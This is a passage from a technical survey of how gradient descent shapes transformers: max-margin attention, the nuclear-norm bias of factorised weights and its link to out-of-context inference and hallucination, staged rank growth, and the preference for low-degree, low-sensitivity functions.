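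Tarzanagh and colleagues call such a token locally optimal. To test a token, we solve the SVM problem with it as the designated token. Its neighbours are the tokens it outscores by exactly 1 in the solution, and it is locally optimal if its token score is higher than theirs. Gradient descent converges to a locally optimal direction if W starts large enough and close enough to that direction. Tarzanagh and colleagues also proved convergence to the globally optimal direction, provided that the first step separates the optimal tokens from the others and later steps preserve a minimum separation.

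A larger token dimension helps gradient descent find the global direction. With enough entries per token, the designated token usually outscores every other token by exactly 1, which makes all of them its neighbours. A suboptimal token then has the optimal token as a neighbour, so it cannot be locally optimal. Tarzanagh and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent finds the global direction in this case. In 500 random trials per dimension, each with five sequences of five tokens, the share of runs that found it approached 100% as the dimension grew. When the optimal tokens could be separated only by a small margin, training tended to settle on worse tokens with a larger margin.

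*Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves convergence to the global direction from any starting direction, assuming that W starts small, the tokens are nearly at right angles to each other, and all non-optimal tokens in a sequence have the same token score. It also gives the first convergence rates. With normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length so that the steps do not shrink, the distance to the limiting direction falls at least as fast as t^(−3/4). Halving this bound takes about 2.5 times as many steps, far fewer than under the 1/log t rate for linear classifiers. The weight on the wrong tokens falls exponentially.

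In Vasudeva and colleagues' example, the assumption about right angles requires the token dimension to grow roughly as the square of the total number of training tokens. For 100 sequences of ten tokens, this is on the order of a million entries per token, if we ignore constants and logarithms. The theorem shows that fast global convergence is possible, but not that ordinary training data meet its conditions.

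### Training the rest of the model

Practical transformers train the key and query matrices K and Q separately instead of their product. This changes the norm in the problem from the Frobenius norm to the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which favours low-rank matrices. Tarzanagh and colleagues showed this for the lowest-loss solutions at each norm, and *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention* proved it for gradient flow. The proof requires a small enough initial loss, equal scores for the non-optimal tokens, and either diagonal K and Q or starting values aligned with the data in a special way. It also assumes that the direction has a limit. In the two-by-two example, both norms give the same W.

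Many theoretical papers still use the merged matrix. According to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which studies attention with Bayesian methods, this is harmless if the keys have far more dimensions than the tokens. In practical models, the keys in each attention head usually have fewer dimensions than the tokens.

Vasudeva and colleagues trained the head together with W instead of keeping it fixed, using random data in which the right token has a larger norm than the other one. W still converges to the maximum-margin direction, but the guaranteed rate drops to 1/log t because the proof uses smaller steps for W.

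*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) studies how scores and values interact in a model with no input. The model has one trainable attention score and one trainable value vector per position, and any position could fit the target equally well. Gradient flow with logistic loss nevertheless moves all of the attention to one position. A position with more attention gets larger updates to its value, and a better value in turn increases its attention. If attention starts out uniform, it always concentrates on the position whose initial value agrees best with the target, so random starting values make the selected position random. This is a strong reason not to read concentrated attention as a sign that the selected token matters for the task. However, the model is a drastic simplification, because all positions in a real layer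 share one value matrix.

For text, the token vectors are usually trainable. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025), the query is the vector p of a special classification token appended to each text. After one gradient step, each word's vector has moved along the fixed head v in proportion to how much more often the word occurs in positive texts than in negative ones. Wu and colleagues then freeze the word vectors and train p. They assume that every text contains exactly one label-revealing word, which occurs with only one label, and that all its other words are equally common with both labels. If p converges in direction, the limit is a maximum-margin direction that selects all the label-revealing words. It may also select some irrelevant words unless a further condition on the margins holds.

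Models with all parameters trained showed much the same pattern on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp, with higher attention scores for words whose association with a label was more one-sided. This helps on new reviews of the same kind, but the selection depends on frequencies alone, so an actor's name that occurs only in positive training reviews counts as much as "superb". A word that never occurs in training gets no updates, so its vector stays random and doesn't indicate whether the word is informative.

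### When attention stays spread out

With a nonlinear head, a mixture of tokens can give a lower loss than any single token, so trained attention does not always settle on one. For this case, Tarzanagh and colleagues propose that W splits into a finite part and a part that grows without limit. The growing part separates a selected group of tokens from the rest, and the finite part sets the proportions within the group. In random trials with a ReLU head, the average correlation between this prediction and the trained W exceeded 0.99 in higher dimensions, while the single-token prediction did poorly. The test excluded runs in which some attention weights were neither clearly zero nor clearly positive, which probably made the agreement look better than it is in general.

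Training can also end before attention becomes sharp. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) trained one-layer models to predict the next token in sequences that mix informative tokens with common, uninformative ones. All versions of the model predicted well, but when the key-query and output-value matrices were each factorised into two trained matrices, the model made many correct predictions with little attention on the informative tokens. To find out why, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the share of attention on those tokens and trained only the output side. With a factorised output-value matrix, a share of 20% was enough to bring the loss close to zero, and above 40% sharper attention brought little further gain. Raising the learning rate of the key-query matrix made attention sharper at a similar loss. Results about the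 limit of endless training may therefore be a poor guide to models whose output side learns quickly.

### Gaussian match-and-copy

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) test whether the margin result extends to a mechanism that language models use. They draw a sequence of tokens independently from one normal distribution and choose one at random as the hidden match. The query is a noisy linear transformation of the match, and the target is a noisy linear transformation of the token that follows it. The model cannot memorise fixed pairs, and only the correlation with the query distinguishes the match from the other tokens.

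When transformers learned this task, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped sharply. At the same time, two attention heads appeared. One, in an earlier layer, attends to the previous token. The other, an induction head in a later layer, finds the match and copies the token after it. Models without attention levelled off at a much higher loss, even with 30 times as many training steps.

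The theory is harder here because the loss is the mean squared error. With a fixed linear head and a decreasing loss, concentrating attention on the optimal token is always best. With squared error, a finite W could reproduce every training target by blending several tokens, without retrieving the match. Even if no finite W fits perfectly, there are usually many directions in which W can grow while the loss goes to zero.

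Gonon and colleagues studied a simplified model with a fixed first layer that links each token to its predecessor, fixed values and a merged key-query matrix W, using data without noise. They proved that, with high probability over the random data, no perfect finite solution exists. If the loss goes to zero, the squared gradients have a finite sum and certain interactions between errors die away, W converges in direction to the maximum-margin solution. Its norm then grows as the logarithm of the number of steps, and attention settles entirely on the matching token.

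These conditions concern the training run itself, so the theorem does not show that training will succeed. Gonon and colleagues checked them on one representative run. In other settings, the cosine similarity with the maximum-margin direction generally reached 0.8 to 0.95 but stayed below 1 throughout training. They could not tell whether those runs were converging slowly or heading in another direction.

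They also tested the learned mechanism on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. They froze the attention blocks of a model trained only on the Gaussian task and retrained just its input and output embeddings. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train from scratch. The mechanism is evidently not tied to Gaussian data, but the retrained embeddings could translate the characters into a form that the frozen blocks already handled. The result is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation than success on unfamiliar inputs without retraining would be.

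### From a large margin to a right answer

The maximum-margin W assigns an attention score to every possible token, including tokens unlike any in the training data. In some tasks we can prove that the resulting choice is right. *How Transformers Learn In-Context Recall Tasks* (2025) analyses a task in which the model must recall the token that followed a trigger earlier in the sequence. The trained attention scores depend only on whether the preceding token is the trigger, so they don't change when the answer is replaced with a token never used as an answer in training. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) considers strings of 0s and 1s laid out on a two-dimensional grid. It proves that, with high probability over the construction, a large enough margin on training strings keeps most of the attention on positions with the correct value, even in far longer strings. Both proofs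 rely on the structure of the task and the way the model represents tokens or positions. Together these ensure that the differences between right and wrong tokens in training also distinguish them in the new inputs.

The sorted lists lack such a structure. They have ten digits instead of two labels, so the theorem does not apply exactly, but we can write down the same constraints, which require the last item of every increasing list of three digits to outscore the others by at least 1. A W that uses only its place entries can meet them with a norm of 0.82, while one that uses only its digit entries needs a norm of 8.63, because the score must rise by at least 1 at each step from digit 1 to digit 9. The W with the smallest norm uses both kinds of entry, but its digit entries are so small that it still selects the 5 on the list 9, 2, 5. If the designer wanted the largest number, maximising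 the margin leads to the shortcut of selecting the last item.

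## Low-rank weights and facts the model was never shown

When training updates two matrix factors instead of their product, the margin results involve the nuclear norm instead of the Frobenius norm. The two norms can favour different solutions when the data leave part of a matrix unconstrained, and in one well-studied task this difference determines whether a model can infer facts absent from its training data.

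### The nuclear norm as the cost of two factors

Suppose a model trains two matrices, A and B, and uses only their product M = AB'. Many pairs have the same product. For instance, doubling A and halving B leaves M unchanged.

The norm in the margin problem covers everything the model trains, so the quantity to minimise is ½(‖A‖_F² + ‖B‖_F²). The cost of using a particular M is the smallest value this can take among all pairs with product M, which turns out to be the nuclear norm:

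‖M‖_* = min ½(‖A‖_F² + ‖B‖_F²) over all A, B with AB' = M.

For single numbers, this is the inequality ½(a² + b²) ≥ |ab|, with equality when |a| = |b|. A matrix M can be written as PSQ', where S is the diagonal matrix of singular values and P and Q have orthonormal columns. If A = P√S and B = Q√S, the squared norm of each factor is the sum of the singular values, so the minimum is at most ‖M‖_*.

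It cannot be lower either. For any factorisation, the sum of the singular values is the trace of P'MQ = (P'A)(Q'B)'. This trace is at most ‖P'A‖_F ‖Q'B‖_F, which is at most ‖A‖_F ‖B‖_F, and therefore at most (‖A‖_F² + ‖B‖_F²)/2. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves the identity in much the same way. Its main text mistakenly squares the nuclear norm, but this does not change which matrix minimises the norm.

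Weight decay, an explicit penalty on the squared weights, has the same effect when it acts on two factors. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that earlier theory showed this for the key and query matrices but did not connect the preference for low rank to generalisation. The preference may be weak for small weights. *Phase Transitions in Attention* uses a Bayesian model in which the entries of the two factors are normally distributed. The resulting penalty on their product resembles the squared Frobenius norm for small singular values and the nuclear norm only for large ones.

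### Filling in a matrix

Suppose we know three entries of the matrix [[1, 1], [1, ?]] and call the missing one x. The squared Frobenius norm is 3 + x², so minimising it fills the gap with 0. The nuclear norm of this matrix is

√(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|).

At x = 0 the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24. It reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where the two rows are equal and the matrix has rank one. Minimising the nuclear norm therefore sets the missing entry to 1.

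Gradient descent on the four entries never changes x, because the loss doesn't depend on it. If the model instead trains two columns a and b and uses their product ab', then x = a₂b₂. Fitting the known bottom-left entry changes a₂, and fitting the known top-right entry changes b₂, so x changes too. Vashisht and Ramaswamy describe this effect for attention layers in general. Under gradient flow, training two factors A and B is equivalent to training their product M = AB' with a preconditioner, an operator that transforms the gradient depending on the current weights. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to M, then M changes at the rate −(GBB' + AA'G), which can be nonzero even where G is zero.

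### People who live in Paris

Huang and colleagues studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws conclusions from facts it learned in training rather than from its prompt. Suppose a model learns that several people live in Paris and that some of them speak French. It then learns that Raul lives in Paris and is tested on whether it infers that Raul speaks French.

The artificial version has 80 names, 20 cities and 20 languages, with four names per city. Each input consists of a name, a relation ("lives in" or "speaks") and an end marker, and the model must predict the answer. The training data include the city for every name but the language for only one name per city. The model is tested on the languages for the other 60 names.

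Huang and colleagues trained two versions of a single attention layer without softmax. One version trained the output-value matrix V directly, and the other trained two matrices whose product is V. These factors were large enough to produce any V, so both versions could express the same functions. Both reached zero training loss, but only the factorised version reached zero test loss. In the version that trained V directly, the part of V that connects the 60 names with languages was all zeros.

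Two theorems explain the difference when the attention weights are fixed. An answer's score is then the sum of two entries of V, one for the name and one for the relation. The first theorem concerns gradient flow, or gradient descent with small enough steps, and describes the limit of the direction of the weights:

- If the model trains V directly, the limit is the V with the smallest Frobenius norm for which the right answer outscores every other answer by at least 1 on every training example.
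- If it trains two factors, the limit meets the first-order conditions of a problem whose solutions have the smallest nuclear norm under the same constraints.

The second theorem solves both minimisation problems. With the Frobenius norm, a person whose language was absent from training gets the same score for every language, so the margin between the right language and any other is exactly 0. With the nuclear norm, the right answer outscores each rival by at least

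min(√(m_train / m_test), 1),

where m_train is the number of people per city whose language is in the training data and m_test is the number whose language is not. Here these are 1 and 3, so the bound is √(1/3), or about 0.58.

The proof leads back to filling in a matrix. Because the cities are interchangeable, there is a solution that treats them all alike. Its nuclear norm is √20 plus 19 times the nuclear norm of

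[[1, 1, 1, 1], [1, x, x, x]].

The four columns stand for the four people in one city. The first row measures how strongly each name favours the right city over the others, and the second row does the same for the language. The total is 59.7 at x = 0 and 58.2 at x = 1, with a minimum of 56.4 at x = √(1/3). With one person on each side of the split, the small matrix is the earlier [[1, 1], [1, x]] and the gap has its full value of 1.

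A margin of 0.58 is enough because V keeps growing during training. When V is ten times the size of the minimum-norm solution, the model gives the right language a probability of 99.9% for people whose language was in the training data and 94% for the others. If the training data include the language of only one person in a hundred, the bound is still positive but only about 0.1, so V must grow much larger before the model gives the right language a high probability for the others. V grows roughly as the logarithm of the training time, so this could take impractically long.

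The trained layer gets the language directly from the name, without first working out the city. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller example of three cities, where the nuclear-norm solution needs only three dimensions. The vectors for the names lie in a plane, and the vectors for the two relations point in opposite directions at right angles to it. Adding a name's vector to the vector for "lives in" gives approximately the vector for the city, and adding it to the vector for "speaks" gives approximately the vector for the language. Raul's vector ends up pointing the same way as those of other Parisians because he lives in the same city, so adding it to the vector for "speaks" also gives approximately the vector for French.

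### How much the theorems explain

This is some of the clearest evidence that implicit bias can determine an answer outside the training data. The two versions share the same data, training loss and set of possible functions, so expressive power cannot explain the difference. The volume hypothesis also seems an unlikely explanation, because Alexander and colleagues' theorem on guessing suggests that a product of two wide random matrices would retain almost no information about its untrained entries.

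The theorems do not fully account for the experiment. For the factorised model, the first theorem guarantees only first-order conditions, while the second describes the global minimum. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier work proved convergence to the global minimum for two classes, but convergence for more classes is a conjecture. The second theorem also needs a technical condition to ensure a unique solution. Huang and colleagues report using AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay), which the theorems do not cover.

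The proof for the factorised model also requires fixed attention. For the version that trains V directly, Huang and colleagues proved that with trainable attention, if all entries of V start out equal, the test loss never falls below log 20 (about 3.0), the loss from guessing uniformly among the 20 languages. They left the corresponding analysis of the factorised model to future work, and none of the theorems covers softmax or more than one layer.

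### False inferences in language models

The theorems treat cities and languages as arbitrary symbols, so they also apply to associations that make no sense. Suppose the training data lists a programming language for some people born in Brazil, and it is always Assembly. The factorised model will infer that other people born in Brazil code in Assembly too. Huang and colleagues argue that the same bias therefore produces both useful generalisation and hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods.

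Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on 100 invented names, using five pairs of facts for each type of association. The training data gave the first fact for everyone and the second for 20% of the people. The table shows the average rank of the expected second fact among ten possible answers, where 0 means the model gave it the highest probability. In the second column, they matched each city with a wrong language.

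| Model | City and language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

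A model that put the five answers of the right type first, but in random order, would have an average rank of 2. In 17 of the 20 cases with arbitrary associations, the models did better than this, though sometimes only slightly. The results are somewhat optimistic because Huang and colleagues tried six learning rates for each model and association and reported the one with the best test rank.

In another test with 500 real names, they randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports and included the sport for half of the people. The average ranks ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for a random order of the ten sports. Llama-3-8B's mean rank of 2.29 was very uncertain, with a standard error of 4.26.

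These experiments show that language models often extend arbitrary associations to new people. They are much weaker evidence that the nuclear norm is the reason. Huang and colleagues did not fine-tune a version of these models with merged matrices. Pretrained models also already associate Paris with French, which probably explains the near-perfect first column. It is debatable whether the false inferences are errors of learning. Extending a pattern is reasonable if every known case follows it, and only knowledge from outside the training data shows that birthplace does not determine someone's programming language.

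### Rank that grows in stages

The nuclear-norm result describes where training ends. Training two factors also affects the order in which a model learns, if the weights start very small. For a single entry m = uv, where g is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to m, u changes at the rate vg and v at the rate ug, so u + v grows as exp(gt) while g stays constant.

Small differences in g therefore become large differences in size. Suppose two such entries start with factors of about one millionth, and the loss pulls on them with strengths g = 2 and g = 1. The first entry's factors reach 1 after about 6.9 units of time, when the second's are still about 0.001. Until then the loss hardly changes, because the weights remain close to a saddle point, where all slopes are zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

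Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues proved in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) that this process repeats in transformers whose attention matrices are diagonal. If the starting weights have size α, each stage begins with a plateau whose length is proportional to log(1/α) and ends with a rapid change. In each stage, at most one attention head gains rank, and the rank of either its key-query product or its output-value product increases by at most one.

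The theorem assumes that only the attention weights train, that one entry is clearly the first to grow large in each stage, and that training settles at a stable point after each stage. The last assumption fails when the weights grow forever, as they can with losses such as cross-entropy, so the stage theorem and the margin theorems mostly cover different situations.

They can also favour different solutions, because the matrix with the lowest rank does not always have the smallest nuclear norm. Suppose the known entries are [[1, 2], [2, ?]]. The nuclear norm is smallest when the missing entry is 1, but the matrix has rank one only when it is 4. If we train two factors of the matrix by gradient flow on squared error, the missing entry approaches 4 as we make the starting weights smaller. A single direction grows first and fits all three known entries, so training stops before a second direction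 can grow.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also used the Adam optimiser to train practical transformers, without diagonal matrices or especially small starting weights. These were image classifiers and GPT-2, an early language model. They measured the difference between the trained and initial matrices by its stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value. The stable rank of the difference rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial matrices. In an image classifier, smaller starting weights made the effect stronger. The trained matrices need not have low rank, since they still contain the random starting values. The experiments did not test whether a low-rank change helps on unfamiliar inputs.

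Later papers describe which parts of an attention model learn first. In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025), the value matrix and the feedforward layers grow while the key and query matrices stay close to their small starting values. The key and query matrices start to change noticeably only afterwards, and their rank then collapses. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) derives a similar order by approximating the dynamics near each saddle point. Other weights first align with a single direction, but the key and query matrices barely move because their gradients vanish near the origin. Intuitively, redistributing attention has little effect when the tokens contribute almost nothing to the output.

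Factorising the key-query matrix also affects whether models learn in stages. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of in-context learning with linear attention, in which models with a merged key-query matrix had abrupt drops in loss, while models with separate key and query matrices learned the principal components of the data one after another.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) bring many of these results into one framework in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They call a solution simple if it needs few hidden units, such as neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads, and training adds complexity in stages. In their account, the weights have low rank if the stages come from the data and are sparse if the stages come from the starting values. A sparse matrix may leave an untrained entry at zero where a low-rank one would fill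 it in.

Small transformers also learn attention patterns in stages. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies multi-head models that learn to use several groups of earlier positions. All the heads first attend to the same group, then gradually specialise in different ones. Training consistently led to separate, sparse patterns, although other ways of dividing the task among the heads would also have solved it.

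It is not clear how far this picture extends to large models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says the link between saddle points and the specialisation of attention heads is not fully established in realistic transformers. It also notes that gradual changes in many heads can produce a sudden improvement in performance, so a sharp drop in loss does not by itself show that the rank has increased. Stages also depend on the optimiser. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that the optimiser Muon learns all directions in parallel when it computes each step from the full data set.

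Some evidence suggests that low-rank attention helps with generalisation, at least in arithmetic. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. In layers that normalise their weights or activations, ordinary weight decay can shrink the weights without simplifying what the layer computes. A penalty similar to the nuclear norm quickly reduced the effective rank of the query and key matrices and widened the range of training-set sizes for which the models eventually generalised. But Li added this penalty explicitly, so the experiment does not show that gradient training alone would find the same solutions.

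## Preference for low-degree and low-sensitivity functions

The theorems about norms and margins concern a model's weights. Other researchers study its outputs, asking whether training favours simple functions among all those that fit the data. Most of this work uses binary inputs, for which simplicity has exact definitions.

### Degree and sensitivity

When every input is +1 or −1, any function of the inputs can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different inputs. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃). The degree of the function is the number of inputs in the longest product, here 3. Parity, which is +1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd, is the product of all n inputs and has degree n.

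A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. In a majority vote of three, a split vote has sensitivity 2, because either voter on the winning side could change the result, and a unanimous vote has sensitivity 0. Six of the eight possible votes are split, so the average sensitivity is 6 × 2/8 = 1.5. The parity of n bits has average sensitivity n, because every flip changes the output.

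Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use a standard formula that connects the two measures:

average sensitivity = sum over all products of (weight² × number of inputs in the product).

For the majority vote, this gives 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5 again. The formula also holds for functions with other numerical outputs if each flip counts as a quarter of the squared change in the output.

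If the outputs are ±1, the squared weights add up to 1, so the average sensitivity can't exceed the degree, but it can be far smaller. For example, the AND of 20 inputs is +1 only if all of them are +1. It has degree 20, but flipping one input can change the output at only 21 of about a million input combinations, so the average sensitivity is about 0.00004. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, describe sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness and note that sensitivity measures are polynomially related to degree. That relation holds for the largest sensitivity at any one input combination, which is 20 for this AND, but not for the average.

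### An input that never changes in training

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies models trained on all of one part of the input space and none of the rest. In the simplest case, x₂ is always 1 in training, so the functions x₁ and x₁x₂ fit the data equally well.

| x₁ | x₂ | Seen in training | Prediction of x₁ | Prediction of x₁x₂ |
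|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | no | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | −1 | 1 |

The functions x₁ and x₁x₂ disagree on every input in the held-out half. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of model learn x₁, which has the lower degree. These models' predictions on the held-out half are therefore all correct if the true rule is x₁ and all wrong if it is x₁x₂.

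Fits of the same degree can be compared by their degree profiles. A degree profile lists the total squared weight at each degree, and profiles are compared from the highest degree down. Exactly one function that fits the training data has the lowest profile, because averaging two different fits with equal profiles would give a fit with a lower one. This function is called the min-degree interpolator.

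The min-degree interpolator can output values that are not valid labels. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and training includes every combination of ±1 inputs except x₁ = x₂ = −1. The min-degree interpolator is then x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 for the missing combination instead of the correct 1. The fit with the lowest average sensitivity is also wrong there, but it gives −1, the same value as at the two neighbouring combinations.

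### Where the low-degree result holds

Abbe and colleagues proved the result for random features models. Such a model is a weighted sum of many fixed random functions of the input, and training changes only the weights. As in the two-weight example, gradient descent from zero reaches the fit whose weights have the smallest norm. With d inputs, a product of k inputs has a squared coefficient of about d⁻ᵏ in a typical random feature, so producing that product with coefficient c requires weights with a squared norm of about c²dᵏ.

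When x₂ is always 1 in training, every mixture (1 − α)x₁ + αx₁x₂ fits the data. If we ignore constants, the penalty on a mixture with d inputs is (1 − α)²d + α²d², which is smallest at α = 1/(d + 1). This share of the higher-degree solution, called the leak, is about 6% with 15 inputs and 1% with 100, so the theorem requires the number of inputs to grow without limit while the target depends on only a few of them. The theorem also requires a suitable activation function, because with ReLU the model doesn't necessarily prefer a product of three inputs to a product of four.

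Proofs also exist for two kinds of linear network trained from very small weights. Here the only choice is whether to fit the constant part of the target with a constant or with an input that never changes in training. The output bias starts to grow immediately, while contributions that pass through several tiny weights hardly change, so the bias fits almost all of the constant part. If the frozen input has weight c in the target, the squared error on the held-out half is about 4c².

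The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with 15 inputs, in which every token could attend to every other, on three tasks. In all three, the learned function was close to the min-degree interpolator. In one task, the target was a weighted sum of the pairwise products of three inputs, and the product of all three was always 1 in training. Each pairwise product then equals the remaining input, so the model learned a weighted sum of single inputs. On the held-out half, the product of all three is −1, so this sum is the negative of the target.

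Ordinary multilayer networks leaked more than these transformers, and large learning rates could increase their leaks. Causal attention, which most language models use and which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, also increased leaks in some cases. Abbe and colleagues tested causal attention with 16 inputs, where the target was the product of two inputs and one of those two was fixed at 1.

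| Inputs in the product | Fixed input | Leak without position vectors | Leak with position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1st | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1st and 2nd | 2nd | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3rd and 9th | 3rd | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 15th and 16th | 15th | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15th and 16th | 16th | 0.47 | 0.01 |

In the other three cases the leak was at most 0.02. On the held-out half, a model with leak α outputs (1 − 2α) times the input that varies. A leak of 0.55 is therefore just enough to give the output the product's sign, but the output's size is only 0.1. The min-degree rule describes most of these models well, but whether it holds can depend on where the relevant inputs are in the sequence.

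### Inputs with more than two values

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions*, tested whether the result extends to non-Boolean inputs. Suppose a model is trained to multiply x₁ and x₂ on examples in which at least one of them is 1. Then x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits every example, as before, but it gives 5 for 3 × 3 instead of 9.

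Pushkin and colleagues proved that random features models learn a function of minimal degree for any real inputs, provided that the random weights inside the features are close to zero. This can fail with many inputs and weights of the usual size. In one of their examples, the target is the constant 1, x₁ is always 1 in training and every other input takes at least three values. With the activation (1 + z)², the model converges to 0.4x₁ + 0.6 instead of 1, so it outputs 1.4 when x₁ is 2. The penalties on different products of inputs add up for two-valued inputs, but they interact when inputs take other values.

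The result holds again if the values are represented by complex numbers spaced evenly around the unit circle, a generalisation of +1 and −1. Pushkin and colleagues found that transformers with ordinary numerical inputs learned both minimal-degree and higher-degree solutions.

If we treat the digits in the sorted-list example as numbers, the last item is x₃, a polynomial of degree 1, while the largest of three digits in any order is not a degree-1 polynomial. A strict preference for low degree would therefore again select the position rule, but these experiments give little reason to expect transformers to have such a strict preference.

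### Why parity is hard for transformers

Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers with random weights tend to compute functions of low average sensitivity, more so than recurrent networks. They also found that trained transformers label inputs missing from the training data in a way that keeps sensitivity low. Hahn and Rofin repeated the second experiment with random functions of ten binary inputs. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 input combinations, then used the trained models to label all 1,024. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals, especially when the training set was small. Random guesses for the missing labels would have left the average sensitivity near 5, so the transformers do prefer low-sensitivity functions, but the experiment doesn't show whether this preference comes from the architecture or from gradient descent.

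In Hahn and Rofin's theory, the preference for low-sensitivity functions comes from the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalisation, flipping one of n inputs changes the output at any other position by at most about 1/n, because attention averages over the inputs. Layer normalisation divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so it greatly amplifies such small changes when the entries are almost equal. As inputs get longer, a transformer needs either larger weights or more amplification to compute parity.

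This makes the solution fragile. A tiny change to the weights usually makes the entries less equal, and much of the amplification disappears. Hahn and Rofin measure the fragility by sharpness, the average squared change in the output after a small random change to the weights. For a transformer with ±1 outputs whose width is more than 12 times its number of layers, they proved that, for very long inputs, even an arbitrarily small change gives a sharpness of at least

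average sensitivity / n, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width.

For parity, the first term is 1, which equals the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. For a majority vote, the average sensitivity grows only as √n, so the first term tends to zero and the theorem predicts no such fragility.

Their experiments with inputs of length 4 to 30 were consistent with this. Sharpness rose with input length in transformers that had learned parity. In transformers that had learned majority or one of two other low-sensitivity functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and rose little. In training runs on parity with 25 inputs, the loss dropped suddenly as the sharpness jumped. The experiments excluded runs that failed to learn the function, so these results don't measure how often training finds such solutions.

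Parity becomes much easier if the model writes down the running parity after each input. Each step then depends only on the previous parity and the next input. In Hahn and Rofin's experiment, sharpness stayed low even at lengths around 300.

The theory explains why sensitive solutions are hard to reach and to keep, but it describes the loss landscape, not the path of gradient descent. It also covers only very long inputs and transformers without causal attention. The bias may not depend on gradient descent, since the theory implies that highly sensitive functions take up little volume in weight space, so randomly chosen weights would tend not to produce them either.

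*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument about volume by counting the input strings at which no single bit flip changes the output. It proves that almost every random transformer with width D and L layers has at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such strings of length N, once N is large enough. Parity has none, so the weights that compute it at all lengths have zero volume. A random Boolean function has at least one such string only about 63% of the time, so the theorem doesn't merely reflect how common insensitive functions are.

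But the function that returns the first input has an average sensitivity of only 1, and the same theorem rules it out. Kövér and colleagues confirmed that transformers learn this function reliably at moderate lengths. For a model of width 4,096 with 32 layers, the guaranteed number exceeds the number of possible inputs when N is below about 535, so the theorem can't apply to sequences that short. It also assumes layer normalisation without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. With that constant, no fixed transformer can compute any function whose output varies, at a fixed margin, for arbitrarily long inputs. These limits are a poor guide to what a model can learn at ordinary lengths.

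Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, connect flat solutions to test error. They construct a transformer for functions with few products of low degree, and assume that training finds a solution with no larger norm or sharpness. The main sharpness term in their error bound then grows as the number of products times the cube of the degree. For a function of 20 inputs with ten products of degree 2, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 training examples if one of its terms is measured numerically, and at about two billion if every term is bounded by theory. The result supports a link between low degree and easy learning, but only for new inputs from the training distribution.

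### A task where the low-degree rule fails

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, found a simple case in which a transformer did not learn the min-degree interpolator. The target is the AND of 20 bits. Half the training examples are all 1s and the others have a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits are always 1. In the test, the single 0 is among the last five bits instead.

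If each 0 bit is written as −1, the min-degree interpolator is x₁ + … + x₁₅ − 14. It equals 1 when the first 15 bits are all 1 and −1 when exactly one of them is −1. The first 15 bits are all 1 in every test input, and the interpolator ignores the last five, so it always gives 1 and is wrong on half of the test inputs, whereas the trained transformer was right on all of them.

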